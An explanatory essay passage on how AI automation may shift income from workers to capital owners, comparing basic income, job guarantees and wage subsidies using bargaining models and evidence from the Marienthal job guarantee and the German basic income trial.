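Wage inequality falls because AI takes over tasks from high earners, but at the very top, income from capital more than makes up for the lost wages. When firms can choose how much AI to adopt, they adopt more, because replacing expensive work saves the most money. In that case, output rises by a fifth while the average wage falls slightly, so owners of capital receive almost all of the gain.

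This is much worse for workers than the farm comparison, partly because the model assumes that each task takes a fixed share of spending. AI's share therefore doesn't shrink as AI gets cheaper, whereas AI Frontiers expects it to. Rockall and colleagues also set the cost saving from replacing labour at 30 percent, which may be far too low if AI prices keep falling 13-fold a year. In their model, no new occupations appear and nobody changes jobs, but there is also no unemployment, and the survey sample leaves out entrepreneurs. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the model shows that wage gaps can narrow while the wealth gap grows much wider.

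Taxing capital would reduce that gap, but it would also shrink the economy. In the version of the model where firms decide on AI adoption, a 15 percent capital tax lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but cuts output by 26.9 percent and average wages by 11.8 percent, partly because firms adopt less AI. A tax on profits from market power would in principle discourage less investment, but the model can't be used to estimate its effect because it assumes competitive firms.

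## Basic income and job guarantees as a way to strengthen workers

A government could tax the income from AI and pay the money out as a basic income. Kasy wants a basic income that lets people turn down or leave bad jobs. Some technology leaders also want a basic income, but for a different reason. On the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity podcast, Kasy rejects what he sees as the Silicon Valley plan, which is to automate everyone's job and then "prevent the revolution" with a small payment.

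### What technology leaders propose

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects AI to do more and more of the work that people do now. Goods and services would become much cheaper, but the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero, and power would shift from workers to the owners of capital. He therefore wants governments to tax capital rather than labour and make every citizen a part-owner. Large companies would hand over 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash. He estimated that within about ten years this could give every American adult $13,500 a year. Elon Musk has gone further and predicted a "universal high income", with robots producing so much that work becomes optional.

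Kasy's description doesn't fit Altman's plan very well. The payment would be about $1,125 a month, close to the €1,200 in the German trial that Kasy helped to run, and Altman says he wants everyone to share in growth. But the plan is mainly about income. Shares can carry votes, so the plan might also give citizens some control over AI companies, though only if they kept their shares and voted together.

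Kasy doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment, so he thinks mostly about people who have jobs or could get them. With a decent fallback, they could stand up to an abusive employer, partner or welfare official.

Many union activists distrust basic income, partly because they associate it with Silicon Valley and partly because some versions would replace public services such as health care and education. Kasy opposes those versions too. He suggests that unions think of basic income as "an unlimited, tax-financed strike fund". A worker who needs €1,100 a month for rent and food and has €1,100 in savings can strike for one month. With a basic income of €1,200 a month, she can strike indefinitely, which gives her employer a reason to settle sooner, but only if the employer needs her back.

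### When a better fallback raises wages

In a simple version of the bargaining models behind Kasy and Lehner's Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief on welfare policy, the worker and the employer split equally whatever they gain from working together:

wage = b + 0.5(p − b)

Here p is what the worker produces in a month, and b is her outside option, the amount she would live on without the job. If p is €3,000 and b is €1,000, the gain is €2,000 and her wage is €2,000. If b rises to €1,600, her wage rises to €2,300, though she is no more productive and never uses the fallback. (These figures are only an illustration.)

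Suppose AI takes over much of her work and p falls to €1,500. With the lower fallback, she would keep her job at €1,250. With the higher one, she would cost more than she produces, so the job would disappear. She would still have her €1,600, which is more than the job would have paid. But no employer would need her work, so she would have no bargaining power, and a strike fund would not help her.

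Kasy's arguments for outside options and for co-determination therefore both depend on AI leaving most workers productive enough to be worth hiring. If AI made most work nearly worthless to employers, his basic income would do much the same as Altman's. Recipients could then defend it only as voters, because they would have lost their leverage as workers. That is a reason to introduce it while workers still have some leverage over how firms use AI.

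The formula also assumes the worker gives up b when she takes a job. That is true of a guaranteed job and of most unemployment benefits, but she would keep a basic income. The table compares three kinds of support, in euros a month.

| Support | Wage if p = 3,000 | Total income | Wage if p = 1,500 | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, lost on taking a job | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
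| 1,600, lost on taking a job | 2,300 | 2,300 | No job | 1,600 |
| 1,000, lost on taking a job, plus a basic income of 600 | 2,000 | 2,600 | 1,250 | 1,850 |

The basic income makes her better off in both cases and doesn't destroy the job, but it doesn't raise her wage. She gets the €600 whether or not she works, so it doesn't change what she loses by leaving.

In *Basic income and labor supply*, Kasy and his co-authors (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) note that an unconditional basic income has no effect on the labour market in standard models of job search. They then build a model in which an extra euro matters less to people who have more money, and jobs differ in conditions as well as pay. In this model, a small basic income can strengthen workers because it makes being out of work much less painful. But a large one can weaken them, because people with plenty of cash care more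 about good working conditions, which they can get only by having a job.

This weakens the strike fund argument less than the general claim about wages, because the simple formula leaves out the danger of running out of money. A guaranteed job fits the formula more closely, because it sets pay and conditions that private employers have to match to keep their staff.

### Subsidies for low-wage work

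Kasy prefers both policies to subsidies for low-wage work, such as the US Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up workers' pay. Suppose a worker who produces €3,000 and has a fallback of €1,000 gets a credit of €400, but only while she has a job. She and her employer now have €2,400 above her fallback to split evenly. Her income rises from €2,000 to €2,200, but the wage her employer pays falls from €2,000 to €1,800, so half of the credit goes to the employer. She would also lose the credit along with her wage if she left, which makes it harder for her to complain.

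He adds that such subsidies can push people to do more paid work than makes sense given their other obligations. He thinks mainstream tax theory supports him here, since a basic income lets people choose how much paid work to do.

But a subsidy, unlike a better fallback, can bring back a job that has been lost. Suppose AI has cut p to €1,500 and the fallback is €1,600. With a credit of €400, the worker would take the job and get €1,750, of which her employer would pay €1,350. If the €1,600 is a benefit that stops when she takes a job, the state also saves money, since it pays €400 instead. Kasy also thinks that work often matters for more than the money, especially to people who have long been excluded from it. For them he wants a job guarantee as well as cash.

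### The Marienthal job guarantee

The idea that work provides more than pay draws heavily on research in Marienthal, an Austrian factory settlement where most residents lost their jobs in the Great Depression. The sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the settlement in the early 1930s. She later argued that people need work to structure their time, keep them active, bring them into contact with others, and give them a shared purpose and a recognized place in society.

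The public employment service of Lower Austria ran its job guarantee in the same place, now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, from October 2020 to March 2024. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, the evaluation by Kasy and Lehner (2025), makes clear that people could join after nine months of unemployment. The University of Oxford's *How job guarantee programmes can eliminate long-term unemployment* gives 12 months, but that is the threshold for long-term unemployment, and the pilot also took people at risk of reaching it.

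Participants began with about eight weeks of training. They could lose their benefits if they skipped it, but could turn down the job that followed without penalty. Some went to private employers. The employment service paid the full labour cost of these jobs for three months and 66 percent of it for another nine. So the pilot used wage subsidies too, although collective agreements stopped employers from cutting pay in response. Most of those who found work joined a new social enterprise that did childcare, gardening, renovation and carpentry. The minimum pay for full-time work was about €1,500 a month.

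Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into 31 pairs of similar people. In each pair, they chose one person at random to start four months before the other. They compared the two groups of 31 in February 2021, when the first group had started work and the second had just begun training. They also compared participants with unemployed people in similar towns.

Everyone who was offered a job accepted it. Of the 112 people who became eligible during the pilot, 80 found jobs: 45 in the social enterprise, 22 with subsidized private employers and 13 in ordinary jobs. Over three and a half years, participants had a job for 771 days on average, compared with 216 days for similar people elsewhere. Subsidized work made up 518 of the 555 extra days. Participants spent 198 days in ordinary jobs, only 29 more than the comparison group. The programme therefore mostly provided jobs itself and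 did little to move people into the regular labour market, which Kasy and Lehner say was not its main aim.

The first group also had €392 a month more in income than the second. Its members scored 0.68, compared with 0.57 for the second group, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures the benefits Jahoda described and financial strain. Their general wellbeing was also higher, but the survey found no significant effect on anxiety or depression. Only about 20 people in each group answered these questions, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

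Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the guaranteed jobs replaced ordinary ones, which is one worry about such programmes. Long-term unemployment in the area fell below 1 percent of the working-age population, a larger fall than in any of the 25 comparison towns. Total unemployment also fell by about one percentage point more than expected, but nearly a third of the comparison towns did at least as well without a programme. Kasy and Lehner calculate that they would have noticed if every guaranteed job had replaced an ordinary one, but partial displacement would have been harder to detect. Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2026), in *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, also found no displacement in another temporary Austrian job guarantee.

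The pilot had a budget of €7.4 million, but the state saved on benefits and got some of the money back in taxes. The Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief estimates the net cost at about €220 per participant a month and the gain in participants' income at €153. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the version that an American Economic Association journal accepted in February 2026, puts the cost at €237 and the gain at €102. The 2025 paper had concluded that higher incomes fully matched the cost. On the journal's figures, they cover less than half of it, so the case for the programme depends on how much one values the other benefits of work. Austria's finance minister seems to have been persuaded, and in May 2025 announced €50 million for a further rollout (Lehner and Kasy, 2025, *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing*).

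The pilot provides little evidence about bargaining power. Someone who quit a bad job would have had to stay unemployed for nine months before getting a guaranteed one, so the guarantee was a weak outside option. Collective agreements also set wages, so employers had little room to adjust them. But the guarantee doesn't seem to have made people stop looking for work. In the months before they became eligible, unemployed people in Gramatneusiedl found jobs faster than those in the comparison towns.

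### €1,200 a month in Germany

The German trial comes closer to testing whether people use an outside option. Starting in June 2021, the non-profit Mein Grundeinkommen used private donations to pay 107 people €1,200 a month for three years. Kasy and his colleagues chose the recipients at random and compared them with 1,580 people who did not get the payment. All were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone when the trial began. Their net monthly incomes were between €1,100 and €2,600, and none received benefits for long-term unemployment.

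The payment had no measurable effect on whether people worked, and Bernhard and colleagues can rule out a change of more than five percentage points either way. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. The government lost around €90 a month per recipient in taxes and social insurance contributions, or 7.5 percent of the payment, though the true loss could be zero.

Recipients also didn't change jobs more often, which surprised the researchers. Kasy's slides for a talk on the two pilots, *Basic Income and Job Guarantee* (2025), report that 21 percent of recipients and 25 percent of the others had a new employer. Recipients' net earnings were €83 a month lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The welfare brief uses the trial to answer critics who fear that employers would cut pay in response to a basic income. This use of the trial is fair, but the trial doesn't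 support the idea that a basic income raises pay either.

Recipients may also have gained at work in other ways. They became more satisfied with their jobs in the second half of the trial, and they saved about €450 a month more than the others. Over three years that would come to about €16,000, a sizeable sum to live on during a strike. The trial was also a poor test of how employers would respond to a basic income, because hardly any of their workers received it. If everyone did, employers might have to offer more for unpleasant jobs.

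The effects on wellbeing were much clearer. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) found in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* that mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.43. These gains would move an average person ahead of roughly 62 percent of the comparison group in mental health and 67 percent in life satisfaction. Recipients felt more in control of their lives, spent more time with friends and gave more money away. On average, 91 percent of the combined improvement remained in surveys 6 and 18 months after the payments ended.

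Other trials in rich countries have been less encouraging. In a US trial that Altman helped fund, recipients got $1,000 a month for three years. The researchers could rule out a mental health improvement of more than 0.028 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the German effect. The share of recipients in the labour force fell by 3.9 percentage points, and recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week. Trials in Canada found no lasting improvement in mental health. A Finnish trial, which paid a basic income in place of unemployment benefits, found no effect on employment.

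Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the US payment was spread too thinly, because recipients' households averaged three people, whereas each German recipient could decide alone how to spend the money. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger welfare state. Both explanations are plausible, but the American recipients were poorer, so one might have expected the money to help them more. The trials differ in too many ways to show why their results differed, and the German result may not hold for families.

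### If AI did take people's jobs

Neither experiment tested job loss from AI, and the welfare brief makes its case for both policies without mentioning AI. The lack of such a test matters particularly for the German wellbeing results, because about 85 percent of the people in the trial had jobs, and Bohmann and colleagues think that staying in work probably contributed to the improvement. Someone who lost their job to AI would get the money but not the colleagues, routine and status that come with work.

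A job guarantee could help with that, but the people in Marienthal differed from those whose jobs AI might take. They had been out of work for about four and a half of the previous ten years. A translator or programmer who had just lost a well-paid job might be much less pleased with an offer of gardening work at €1,500 a month, less than half the local average wage. The social enterprise also had to find useful work for only a few dozen people. With thousands of applicants, creating worthwhile jobs and avoiding competition with local businesses would be harder. Kasy lists scale as an open question.

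For basic income, his slides list the effects of the necessary taxes, the time horizon and changes in the wider economy. Paying €1,200 a month to more than 80 million German residents would cost over €1.1 trillion a year, about a quarter of the country's output, before any of it came back in tax. People with higher incomes would pay back more than they received, but in the trial donors covered the cost and nobody's taxes went up. If AI reduced wages, income tax would raise less just as more people came to depend on the payment, and the government would have to collect more from the owners of AI.

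A permanent payment might also change behaviour more than one that ends after three years. Few people give up a career for temporary support, but some might if they knew it would last. They might also be more willing to quit a bad job, which is what Kasy hopes for. Alaska has paid residents a permanent yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and economists found that the dividend did not change overall employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. However, it is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, which is far too little to live on.
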